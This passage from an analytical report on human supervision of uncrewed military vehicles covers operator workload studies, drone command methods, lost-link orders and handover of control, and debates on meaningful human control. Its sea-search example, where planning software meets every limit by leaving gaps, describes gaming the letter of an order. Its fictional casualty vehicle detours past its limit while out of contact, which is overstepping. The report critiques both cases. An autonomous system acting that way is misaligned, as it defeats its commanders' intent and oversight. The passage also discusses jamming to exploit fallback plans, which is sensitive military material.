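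Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, developed this approach over three experiments and found that fan-out depended on how well the robot's ability matched the operator's pattern of attention. If so, a navy that buys vehicles with better autonomy may benefit little until its operators learn how long they can safely look away from them.

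Perkins also extended the model to group commands, for which the older formulas do not work. If one 30-second order keeps ten vehicles working for 120 seconds, an operator could in principle run five such groups, or 50 vehicles. Perkins's measurements showed that an operator commanding groups can see and direct less of what each vehicle does.

### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

The best-known military test of group commands was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It held six field exercises in mock towns that the US military uses for training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on one team's work in the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concludes that a single human can.

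The "swarm commander" wore a virtual reality headset that displayed a model of the town, and could not directly see the small ground robots and aircraft. The commander could launch groups of vehicles from a plan prepared in advance, or order a "tactic" such as surveying a building. Software normally chose which vehicles to send, and each vehicle planned its own route. Printed tags represented bombs, enemies and civilians, which made them much easier for the robots to recognize than the real things would be in a real town.

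To estimate workload, the team recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with the noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speaking and listening load. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the estimate of visual load came from a model of a person supervising one simulated aircraft, the same task the networks had been trained on. Every five seconds the system combined all the estimates into a score from 0 to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload.

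Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload. The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams told Mobility Engineering Technology that workload crossed the limit frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

The percentage varied widely between shifts. The next table groups the shifts by commander and gives the number of vehicles available, not the number moving at any one time. "Virtual" vehicles existed only in simulation, but the commander gave them orders in the same way as real ones.

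| Commander | Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 November, 13:00 | 80 virtual | 0.9% |
| A | 11 November, 15:00 | 26 virtual | 9.5% |
| A | 11 November, 18:00 | 17 to 93 virtual | 0% |
| A | 13 November | 74 real, 20 virtual | 2.2% |
| A | 14 November | About 90 real, plus virtual | 0.5% |
| A | 17 November, 14:00 | 31 real | 0% |
| A, sharing with B | 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, 50 virtual | 0% |
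| B | 11 November, 16:30 | 26 virtual | 0% |
| B | 12 November | 55 real, 25 virtual | 3.3% |
| B | 16 November | 91 real, later 30 virtual | 7.7% |
| B | 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 125 virtual, later 81 real and 30 virtual | 6.1% |
| B | 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |

Commander A's worst shift had only 26 vehicles, and Commander B had the same number later that afternoon without any overload. Commander B's two worst shifts involved many vehicles, but other things were also happening during both.

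On 16 November, important visitors watched the first 35 minutes, and the team launched everything at once to impress them. Overload accounted for 16% of workload estimates while the visitors were there and 5% afterwards. Workload peaked while B was trying to work out which aircraft were still blocked over the launch area and whether returning aircraft had finished their task or been "neutralised" by a simulated enemy.

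The longest spell of overload in the exercise came during the noon shift the next day, when the radio network kept failing and B was trying to give orders to only 30 virtual vehicles. Half an hour later B had more than 100 virtual vehicles operating, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

The commanders' own accounts support this. Both disliked choosing vehicles one by one. Commander A once had to pick out only the simulated aircraft from a mixed group, knowing that launching a real one by mistake might endanger the safety crew. Late position data was another problem, and A described working with a display at least half a minute behind as "flying blind." Both also mentioned the effort of answering colleagues and then finding their place again in the virtual town.

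Adams and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the estimates. A racing heart raises the physical workload score even if the person is standing still, and B gave the maximum stress rating shortly before the visitors' demonstration. The lack of a direct measure of visual load is a more serious weakness, since A judged visual load to be the largest part of the job. Only two people took part, and both had helped to build the system.

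The paper also measures the commanders' workload, but has no comparable score for what they missed or how well the swarm performed. The "one human" in command relied on other people to change batteries, keep watch for safety, run the software that passed on orders, and explain what the team leader wanted, so a force that used 1:100 as a staffing ratio would be badly short of people.

### Seventy-six delivery drones

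Adams's university, Oregon State, later worked with the drone delivery company Wing to study a quieter job. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six of Wing's certified pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot did an hour with about 30 aircraft in flight, and later an hour with an average of 76. In the first hour, half of the pilots had ten launch sites and half had 24. All six had 24 in the second.

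The aircraft accepted orders, flew and landed by themselves. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather, and could pause new departures for the whole fleet. Workload was scored from 0 to 100, with 60 again marking overload. The average was 28.5 or 29.4 with about 30 aircraft, depending on the number of launch sites, and 29.2 with 76 aircraft.

This fits Adams and colleagues' hypothesis that the number of aircraft would make no difference. The computer model of workload that they built for comparison did predict a rise, though a modest one. They reasoned that scanning a display becomes more efficient as it fills up, so they made workload in the model follow the logarithm of the number of aircraft *n*:

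workload = *a*(1 + 0.5 ln *n*)

Here *a* is the workload of monitoring one aircraft. Going from 30 to 76 aircraft, about 2.5 times as many, raises this value by only about 17%. The full model, which added the other duties, predicted overload in both conditions, with scores of 78 and 92, but the pilots were not close to being overloaded.

Eye tracking suggests why fleet size had little effect on workload. With 76 aircraft, 54% of the pilots' fixations were on the display of crewed air traffic and 19% on the display of Wing's own aircraft. A pilot has to give a stray light aircraft the same attention, and responds with one command, whether it threatens 30 drones or 76. The larger fleet produced a statistically reliable but very small increase in workload when two crewed aircraft appeared in the same ten-minute period.

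The report overstates its results when it says they "debunk" the theory that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, so practice may have hidden some of the harm. Pilots also didn't always pay attention when their workload was low. They answered more than 92% of the questions about their situation correctly, but most of the questions were easy because nothing was about to change. Two minutes after the weather turned bad in the first session, four of the six pilots had apparently not reacted properly, and three still gave a wrong answer after more than five minutes. They did better in the second session, when they knew what to expect.

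For a military operator, taking five minutes to notice the one event that matters would be a serious failure, even with a comfortable workload score. The study is still good evidence that adding similar aircraft to a similar job demands little extra from the pilot.

### Keeping track of each one

The number of vehicles matters more when a person has to follow every one. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 members of the public watched seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms, shown as coloured dots flying across a map. The swarms had 4 to 24 drones, and the number could change from one clip to the next. One dot disappeared partway through each clip, and participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

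After a small increase in the number of drones, people tended to rate their workload the same as or lower than when the number had already been that high. After a small decrease, they tended to rate it the same as or higher than when the number had already been that low. Hunt and colleagues call these effects "easing in" and "workload residue". Both disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, which they explain as a shock that resets the operator. Small changes had little effect on accuracy. After larger changes, people were less accurate if the number had increased and more accurate if it had decreased.

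A simpler explanation for the ratings is that someone who rates a new clip every few seconds may stay close to their last answer. That would make ratings too low after an increase and too high after a decrease, until the change became too big to ignore. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could use large changes to clear the residue. Trying this on the basis of such ratings would be rash, especially by adding drones, because accuracy fell after large increases. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and handle unfamiliar problems.

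*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) tested whether pilots knew where their uncrewed aircraft were. At the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, five professional military helicopter pilots sat in an attack helicopter simulator and assigned 44 tasks to a growing group of uncrewed aircraft. Eight times, they received a message to look at a particular one. The researchers measured the time between the pilot's gaze leaving the message and finding that aircraft on the map.

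| Uncrewed aircraft | Responses | Median time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 seconds | 0.74 seconds |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 seconds | 0.68 seconds |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 seconds | 1.00 seconds |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 seconds | 0.96 seconds |

Shillig and colleagues expected pilots to keep track of five to seven objects, but concluded that awareness already declined with more than two. Their results don't support that conclusion, because none of the differences was statistically significant and pilots found their aircraft faster with four than with three. Practice and fatigue could also have affected the times, since the number of aircraft increased during the session.

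Pilots who knew where an aircraft was looked almost straight at it. Less certain pilots often looked first at the wrong aircraft, typically one they had just dealt with. Half a second spent searching a map hardly matters, but giving an order to the wrong aircraft could. The experiment didn't measure how often pilots did this.

### When the number of vehicles matters

These results are consistent if one separates the work each vehicle adds from the work the operator has regardless of the number of vehicles. Suppose that talking to colleagues and watching the surroundings takes 25% of an operator's time. If each vehicle also needs 30 seconds of attention every 150 seconds, it adds another 20%, and three vehicles bring the operator to 85%. If each vehicle needs those 30 seconds only once every ten hours, 76 of them add about 6%, and ten more would add less than 1%.

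Wing's pilots were close to the second case. They mostly watched traffic and weather, and one command applied to every aircraft. Hunt and colleagues' participants couldn't treat the swarm as a unit, because any one of the dots might vanish. Rebensky and colleagues' four-aircraft experiment was also closer to the first case, since each new picture needed a label.

The OFFSET commanders could manage a hundred vehicles while the software chose which ones to use and the vehicles found their own way. Sometimes, though, the commanders had to select aircraft by hand, free blocked ones or find out which had been disabled. Their workload followed the number of these individual problems much more closely than the number of vehicles. Pre-set plans reduce the attention each vehicle needs, but only while the plans fit the situation.

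Cummings and Mitchell report that earlier simulations had put the limit anywhere from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. Much of that range probably reflects differences in the operator's job. A ratio such as 1:8 means little without a description of what the operator must do for each vehicle, how often, and what happens to a vehicle that has to wait. A delivery drone can land or fly home, but a ground robot that stops under enemy observation may be lost within two minutes.

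An enemy will also try to overload operators by jamming the network or disabling many vehicles at once. A force that bases its ratio of vehicles to operators on average workload will therefore have too few operators when it needs them most. It would be safer to base the ratio on trials in which several vehicles fail at once, though operators would then often have little to do and could get bored. Boredom may be why Wing's pilots missed the weather.

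### Sharing vehicles between operators

If one operator can't manage, the obvious remedy is to add another. With the same 120 and 30 seconds as before, two operators with four vehicles each would keep each vehicle waiting 24 seconds on average. If they shared all eight, with whoever was free taking the next request, the average wait would fall to about 14 seconds. But the free operator may not know what a colleague has been doing with the vehicle, and spending an extra five seconds per request to find out would cancel the gain.

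*Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) uses a desktop simulation to examine how coordination between operators adds to the complexity of flying several remotely piloted aircraft. The study varies the task load, starting from two aircraft, as well as the number of operators and how they divide the work. This design separates the effect of coordination from the effect of the number of aircraft per operator, since two operators with eight aircraft have the same ratio as one operator with four, but only the pair has to coordinate.

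The OFFSET team tried a two-person crew once, on the afternoon of 18 November. The commanders, A and B, split their part of the town into west and east, and B handled the launch plan for both. Adams and colleagues recorded workload only for A, who was not overloaded despite the largest number of vehicles in the exercise. A said that sharing had lowered the workload and credited trust in B. B felt that the workload had risen. There was more talk in the room, B had to warn A about orders that might conflict, and it was sometimes unclear which commander had caused an event near the boundary.

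One shift is too little evidence to decide how to divide such work, particularly since network failures interrupted it and B's workload wasn't measured. It suggests that operators need to talk much less when a fixed boundary separates their areas, but that problems arise where the areas meet. A fixed boundary also leaves one operator idle while the other has a queue. A crew could instead divide the work by function, with one person handling routes and another examining what the cameras find, but then every vehicle would need both of them.

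Marshall, Sanderson and Neal (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach To Work Design for Crew*, wrote that nobody yet knew how best to distribute work among the crews of future remotely piloted aircraft. They proposed analysing the work first, then using computer models to compare ways of dividing it, and finally testing people in simulators. The queueing models above are a reasonable start for the second step, if the modeller adds the time people spend telling each other what they are doing.

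## Giving orders to uncrewed vehicles and losing contact with them

The attention a vehicle needs depends largely on how its operator gives it orders. At Fort Campbell, the OFFSET commanders kept dozens of vehicles busy with a few broad commands, but struggled when they had to select aircraft one by one. Broad commands save work because software fills in the details. But the software may choose different details than the operator would have, and the operator can correct it only while the radio link lasts.

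### Three ways to order a search

Suppose an operator is using four uncrewed aircraft to find a small boat in a patch of sea 20 km long and 12 km wide. Each aircraft flies at 80 km/h, and its camera covers a strip 1 km wide. The patch divides into 12 strips, which take 15 minutes each to fly. With three strips per aircraft, the search takes 45 minutes, ignoring turns and the flight out.

The operator could enter waypoints, which are points on the map that an aircraft flies to in turn. The operator could also call a "play", a named plan whose details the software fills in. The term comes from American football, where players carry out a rehearsed move when they hear its name. A third option is to set a goal with limits and leave the method to the software.

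| Order | What the operator enters | What the software decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 24 points, one at each end of every lane | How to fly from point to point | An aircraft turns back, and nobody searches its lanes |
| Play | "Search area", the outline of the patch and the type of target | Which aircraft to send, and their lanes and heights | The play assumes a drifting boat, but this one is under way |
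| Goal with limits | Find the boat within 45 minutes, keep one aircraft in reserve, stay out of a neighbour's airspace | The whole method, including how thoroughly to search | The software keeps to every limit by leaving gaps |

Waypoints leave the least room for misunderstanding, because the aircraft go where the operator told them to. But a list of points doesn't include their purpose. If one aircraft turns back at the start, the operator has to notice and enter six more points for the others. This extra work is one reason fan-out is low with waypoints.

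With a play, the software could share out the missing lanes by itself. Trouble is more likely to come from the assumptions the designer built into it. Flying up and down lanes works well if the boat is adrift, but a boat making 10 km/h crosses a lane in six minutes and could slip into water an aircraft has already searched. An operator who knows the play's name but not its assumptions might then report that the area is empty.

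The goal in the table contains an easily missed conflict, because with one aircraft in reserve, the other three can fly only nine lanes in 45 minutes. A human crew would probably have asked the operator what to do. The software could report the problem and wait, launch the reserve or finish late. It could also spread nine lanes evenly across the patch and leave a quarter of the water unseen, which would break none of the limits because the operator never set a minimum for coverage.

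One safeguard is separate software that checks the limits. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system from their company, MSBAI, in which learned models propose actions and a rules engine checks every consequential one against hard limits. The engine can block an action, which is much stronger than instructing a model to be careful. People set the intent and the limits, and can override the system. MSBAI has used it to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft, though the best evidence for it comes from engineering simulations and from tracking objects in orbit. In the sea search, a check like this should keep the aircraft out of the neighbour's airspace, but it would still pass the plan with the gaps because no rule forbids them.

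*Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes how an Australian team moved through similar stages during a DARPA robotics contest in which one operator had to control a mixed group of robots underground. In the early rounds, the robots mostly followed waypoints or went to places the operator had marked. Later the operator gave them a starting location, and they explored for long periods without help. In the team's cave tests, software divided the tasks among the robots, and the operator could influence its choices.

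Some more recent systems leave more decisions to the operator. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a robot team explored from a simulated planetary lander, and the operator chose where to look by placing points of interest on a map. This let the operator use distant landmarks that the robots' sensors had difficulty detecting. The operator also avoided sending several robots into the same dangerous spot, and steered a robot directly if its autonomy failed. A mission can therefore mix broad orders with remote control, and operators need to be able to do both.

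### Two experiments on directing a team

*Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics Into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics* (Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study from West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants directed four simulated robots in two ways: by entering waypoints for each robot separately, and by entering a single waypoint for the whole team and letting the robots coordinate their own movement.

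The two methods were very similar in completion time, perceived mental load and ease of use, but differed significantly in how well participants could keep the robots in a wedge formation while staying aware of the situation. Designers who compared only workload ratings would have missed this difference. The single waypoint may have saved little work because there were only four robots. Entering a separate waypoint for each would take much longer with a hundred.

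The US Air Force Research Laboratory's base-defence study compared two ways for an operator and a teammate to divide the work. Participants managed several simulated uncrewed vehicles from a control station designed for one person. In the operator-driven arrangement, which corresponds to supervisory control, the operator directed the teammate's work. In the role-driven arrangement, which corresponds to teaming, each had a role with its own tasks. Every participant worked under both arrangements, in simpler and more complex missions. Some had a human teammate and others an automated one.

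The human teammates are a valuable part of this design because they allow a comparison with software teammates. If a role-driven arrangement works better with both, the benefit comes from having clear roles. If it works better only with human teammates, the software probably lacks something that people bring to a shared job, and reorganising the team won't supply it.

### Choosing a plan from a fighter cockpit

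A fighter pilot has even less time to enter waypoints. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a cockpit display for directing multiple drones, which researchers at the German Aerospace Center developed with several fighter pilots. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, the planning software proposes a plan for every aircraft, and the drones carry it out largely on their own.

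While a plan is running, the display shows a map and a summary of the plan. From top to bottom, the summary shows the expected success rate, figures for how well the plan meets the objectives and for risk, and icons for details such as timing and danger to the drones. Icons are light grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Pilots see more information only when they click on an icon.

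In the paper's example, eight drones are about to strike an airfield when a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway. The expected success rate falls, and the icons for tasking and danger to the drones turn red. The software proposes two new plans and shows them beside the current one. A map shows which drone would attack which target under each new plan, and a timeline shows when. One plan might destroy more targets while the other loses fewer drones. Ernst and colleagues want a person to choose between them because the choice depends on priorities, and sometimes on ethics.

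The headline number, the expected success rate, needs more thought. In one example, a plan meets 60% of the objectives at 80% risk and has an expected success rate of 40%. Ernst and colleagues describe the success rate as the sum of the other two measures, but 40% is the average of 60% and 20% (100% minus the risk). If the software calculates it that way, a plan to fly straight home, meeting none of the objectives at no risk, would score 50%, higher than the plan in the example. This could matter a good deal, because a pilot in a hurry might compare only the success rates.

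In simulators, airline and drone pilots using earlier displays of this type identified faults accurately and rated the displays as clear. Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the new design with fighter pilots. Spotting a red icon is also easier than judging whether one plan is really better than another, particularly when the software that wrote both plans also scores them.

### What an order needs if the link may fail

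An enemy will try to break the link between operator and vehicle, and hills, weather and distance can also do so. An order therefore has to include decisions that the operator would otherwise make later. For the sea search, it might read:

> Search until 14:00. If you lose contact for two minutes, switch to the backup radio. If you still have no contact after ten minutes, finish your lane, fly to point B and circle there. Stay out of the neighbour's airspace, and do not follow the boat. At 25% fuel, land at the coastal airstrip. If the frigate hands over control, or is silent for 30 minutes, take orders from the shore station.

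The fallback here is to finish the lane and go to point B. Carrying on for a while suits a search, because an aircraft can store its pictures and send them later. Stopping could leave a ground vehicle in the open or a boat adrift in a shipping lane. Returning to a ship is hard because the ship moves. After three hours at up to 20 knots, it could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles of where the aircraft left it, an area of more than 11,000 square nautical miles. A returning aircraft might also lead the enemy to the ship. A fixed meeting point away from the ship avoids both problems.

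If the waiting times are too short, the aircraft will abandon the search whenever the radio link drops briefly. An enemy who has worked out the fallback could also make all four aircraft leave the area by jamming their radio link for about ten minutes.

Limits on what a vehicle does after losing contact work only if the vehicle can check them without help. An aircraft can measure its own fuel, height and position, but it can't follow an instruction to keep away from friendly boats if it receives their positions only over the broken link. The operator would have to set a fixed area to avoid instead, which gets less accurate as the boats move.

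An order to an uncrewed vehicle needs an expiry time because conditions can change while the vehicle is out of contact. An area of sea with no friendly boats at noon may be full of them by evening, and the operator would have no way to update the order. Expiry matters even more for a vessel that can stay at sea for months. At 10 knots, it covers 240 nautical miles a day, possibly on an order that its operator already wants to withdraw.

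### Who takes over

In a planned transfer of control, the receiving station first confirms that it has a working link and the vehicle's current orders. The vehicle then switches to that station and ignores commands from the old one, and both stations check that the switch has happened. Without this check, both operators may think they are in control, or neither may. The new operator also needs to learn what the vehicle was doing and why, which takes time even when the equipment works perfectly.

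A sunken ship can't do its part of this procedure, so the order has to name a successor in advance. But a drone can't tell a sunken ship from one keeping radio silence. If the shore station takes over after 30 minutes and the frigate then starts transmitting again, the drone could receive two sets of orders, so the plan has to specify which station has priority.

Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this problem in November 2026, after the US Navy announced that an uncrewed surface vessel had deployed with the USS Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) reports that no carrier group had previously deployed with an uncrewed vessel too large to stow on a ship. The Navy did not name the vessel, but Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier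 Strike Group for first time* (2026) notes that its maker, Leidos, had already identified it as Seahawk, a 145-ton trimaran.

*Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), a Leidos press release reprinted by Seapower Magazine, lists Seahawk's abilities. The vessel navigates by itself, follows the international rules for avoiding collisions and steers around areas its operators have marked off limits. If its main communications path fails, it can use another. It has also followed waypoints without GPS and stayed on track when it began using GPS again.

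These abilities cover the limits and the backup radio in the sample order. The list omits what Seahawk does if every communications path fails, how long it would carry on, and which station would take over. The Navy may well have settled all this in private, and it would have good reason to keep its plan secret, because an enemy could more easily exploit a fallback it had read about. Without seeing the plan, outsiders can't judge whether it is sound.

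The successor could be an operations centre on shore instead of another ship. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) describes a US Navy exercise in late 2025 in which aerial and surface drones from the USS Cooperstown sank a retired frigate. Operations centres on shore, rather than the crew of the launching ship, coordinated the attack. If a ship like the Cooperstown were lost, such a centre might keep control of the drones. But it would depend on long-distance links, and an enemy able to sink the ship would probably be attacking those too.

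### What remote ship operators lose

Lynch observes that someone supervising an uncrewed ship lacks physical cues, and this is true even while the link is working. A sailor on board can feel the ship start to roll differently, hear a failing bearing and smell burning insulation. An operator ashore gets these signs only if the ship has a suitable sensor and the software sends its readings. Leidos designed Seahawk's machinery to run for months without maintenance or a crew, which reduces the need for repairs. The ship still needs fuel, and The Maritime Executive reports that a destroyer had practised refuelling it from astern.

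Besides operating sensors, a crew also notices things that nobody asked it to look for, such as a contact that seems out of place. *The Ghost Armada Problem*, a blog post about naval intelligence, warns that a navy could build a large uncrewed fleet and have too few people to make sense of what it detects. The post is an opinion piece, but the concern is reasonable.

Suppose a remote operator tells an uncrewed vessel to report any warship, and a trawler passes with no nets out, in an area with no fish. A human lookout would probably mention it. Software that correctly classified the contact as a trawler would not report it. The operator could ask for reports on every contact, but would then receive hundreds about ordinary boats. Software that flags unusual behaviour would help, provided its designers had a good idea of what is usual in those waters.

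### Meaningful human control

Lawyers and diplomats have approached the same problem by asking what people must be able to do for a machine to be under their control. The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from concern about weapons that might operate over large areas for long periods without a supervisor. There is no agreed definition. From earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues take four elements that most definitions share:

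- Operators have enough training, and get clear enough information, to make informed decisions about using the system.
- They can intervene to change its settings, switch it off or stop an attack, and have enough time to do so.
- Designers have built and tested the system so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- People remain accountable for it from design to disposal.

The UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

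Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong standard for most military robots. Their most practical objection is that constant supervision needs a constant link, which the enemy can attack, and the vehicle is useless without it. They also argue that waiting for a person gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Finally, they argue that armies already assign responsibility through command, as when a general is responsible for a division without controlling each soldier.

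### Mission command for machines

One proposed alternative is "meaningful human command", which extends mission command to machines. It relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army, and most Western armies say they follow it, though in rather different ways.

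Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a somewhat different meaning, based on the advance directives that patients write in case they become unable to speak for themselves. A commander would set out beforehand what a system may do in various situations. The sample order for the sea search is a small example. The comparison with medicine is apt because both kinds of document matter most when their authors cannot be consulted.

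Hepworth and colleagues tested six principles of mission command against their fictional casualty vehicle. The table shows whether they thought each principle could apply to machines, alongside the judgements Robert Bunker made for the Association of the United States Army in 2020.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Their reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can have confidence in the vehicle, but it cannot trust the commander |
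| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes | Software can hold a working model of the mission and its limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | The intent gives software goals and limits to plan with |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can set the result without prescribing a method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle finds its own way around an obstacle |
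| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Software can calculate and compare risks |

The four changes from "yes and no" to "yes" rest partly on recent progress in AI and partly on the story. The story is weak evidence, because the writers decided that its machine would understand the commander. A real test would be to give a vehicle a spoken statement of the commander's intent, change the circumstances and count how often it did what the commander wanted.

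Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge a gap that undermines their "yes" on shared understanding. Researchers have measured it only on the human side, and nobody has properly defined it for the machine. Humans can also misunderstand the machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always stays close to the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers think it has bonded with the sergeant like a dog.

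The "yes" on risk acceptance may be the most doubtful, even though Bunker agreed. Software can estimate that a route has a 20% chance of detection, but the vehicle has nothing at stake. In the story, the commander accepts a risk that falls on the wounded soldier.

### When nobody can intervene

One objection to Hepworth and colleagues is that command without control may leave nobody able to stop a mistake, and their own story illustrates the risk. A fallen tree blocks the casualty vehicle's path, and a detour would add 7% to the journey, over the commander's 5% limit. The vehicle sends the required message, but the message doesn't get through, and the vehicle starts the detour anyway. The message arrives when the vehicle is partway around, and the commander approves.

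For part of the journey, the vehicle was beyond its limit and out of contact, carrying an unconscious passenger. If the commander had learned of an enemy patrol on the detour during that time, nobody could have stopped the vehicle. The approval came too late to be much of a decision, although Hepworth and colleagues present the episode as mission command working properly.

Waiting might have been worse, since the soldier needed surgery and the radio might have stayed dead for an hour. Armies have always accepted that human subordinates lose contact and use their own judgement. This precedent is probably the best argument for meaningful human command, but it is weaker for machines than for people because a single software fault can affect a whole fleet.

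The order was also incomplete, because it didn't specify whether the vehicle should wait for an answer after notifying the commander, or what it should do if the link failed. The 5% limit was ambiguous too. If the software measures each deviation against its latest estimate of the journey time, the vehicle could take five detours of 4% each without reporting any of them, and arrive almost 22% late. A better order might have been: "If you can't reach me within two minutes, take any detour of up to 10% in total. Beyond that, stop under cover and keep calling."

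With an order like that, the commander has made the decision in advance, so command and control conflict much less. But the order can't cover unforeseen events, so how far to rely on it should depend on what the vehicle can do wrong. A vehicle that takes a bad detour can often turn back when contact returns, but a missile strike can't be undone. The case for requiring the ability to intervene is therefore strongest for weapons. Hepworth and colleagues want their approach to cover all military AI, including weapons, but they don't test it on a weapon in their story.

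### The case against mixed forces

One attraction of sending Seahawk out with a carrier is that people can step in more easily when a crewed ship is nearby. Fabey (2026) reports in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force* that the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, advises the Navy to rely less on such arrangements and develop more operations that use only uncrewed systems. The institute based this advice on wargames that, according to Janes, it ran with the Navy over three years.

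Bryan Clark, a senior fellow at the institute, told Fabey that teaming crewed and uncrewed systems makes both worse and wastes the advantages of each. He gave the example of a submarine or stealth fighter, which can stay hidden only if its uncrewed partner is equally hard to detect. A partner that is stealthy and has enough range will be complicated and expensive, so the Navy could buy only a few and would hesitate to lose them. Clark thinks the Navy's experiments have mostly treated uncrewed systems as extra sensors, decoys or missile stores for crewed ships.

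He acknowledges that a vessel like Seahawk could carry extra missiles for a carrier group. The stealth argument is weaker there because a carrier group isn't trying to hide as a submarine does. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao had the same use in mind when he called the deployment a force multiplier and asked his audience to imagine having more guns at sea.

Cao also gave an example that supports Clark's position. He said the Navy had used uncrewed underwater vehicles to clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz, and that it could not have done this in a contested area without them. The Navy wanted to avoid exposing crews to Iranian attack by sending crewed minehunters along.

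Distance is the main obstacle to operating without crewed ships. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said in October 2026 that repeating Ukraine's success with uncrewed systems would be much harder across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. Small vehicles can't cross an ocean by themselves, so a ship or aircraft has to bring them within range. Sea Hunter, Seahawk's older sister ship, traveled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to California in 2026, but it did so without facing enemy fire or radio jamming.

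Wargames can show which combinations of forces look promising under their designers' assumptions. They are less useful for testing whether an operator thousands of miles away would notice that a vessel had misinterpreted its order, unless the designers build such mistakes into the game. An all-uncrewed force would have no crew nearby to take over, so it would depend more on what its operators wrote in its orders before it left.

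## When operators accept or reject machine advice

Planning software like the fighter cockpit display proposes an order, which the operator has to accept or reject. Operators can err by accepting wrong advice, which is called misuse, or by rejecting right advice, which is called disuse. Suppose the software overlooks a storm and recommends sending an uncrewed boat through it to search a bay. An operator who sends the boat is misusing the advice. If there is no storm and the boat is the best choice, sending an aircraft instead is disuse.

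The terms come from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley, who linked misuse to too much trust and disuse to too little. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, matched the possible outcomes to the vocabulary of signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
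|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Proper use ("hit") | Disuse ("miss") |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse ("false alarm") | Proper rejection ("correct rejection") |

A "false alarm" here is an operator's mistake of accepting wrong advice, not an alarm from the machine. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches the machine's reliability, so that people accept most of its correct advice and reject most of its wrong advice.

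### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues wanted to improve calibration through transparency, which is how much a system shows of its aims, its reasons and the results it expects. Their model has three levels, patterned on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | Send the boat to search the bay |
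| 2. Reasons | How it arrived at the proposal, and within what limits | Speed matters most on this mission, and the boat is faster than the aircraft today |
| 3. Expected results | What should happen, how likely that is, and how uncertain the forecast is | The boat should arrive in 20 minutes, give or take five |

In Endsley's scheme each level builds on the one before, but an operator may not need all three levels of transparency. Someone in a hurry might manage with only the proposed action and its expected result. But experimenters have usually added the levels in order, so there is little evidence on whether the third works without the second.

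Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency always to raise trust, because a display that reveals poor reasoning should lower it. Researchers in many later experiments report higher trust ratings as a benefit, but higher trust is a benefit only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it.

The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a test of the model with a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the mule on a display. When the display showed the mule's expected results as well as its aims and reasons, participants understood its behaviour better and predicted its next actions better. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement, and workload was about the same with every display.

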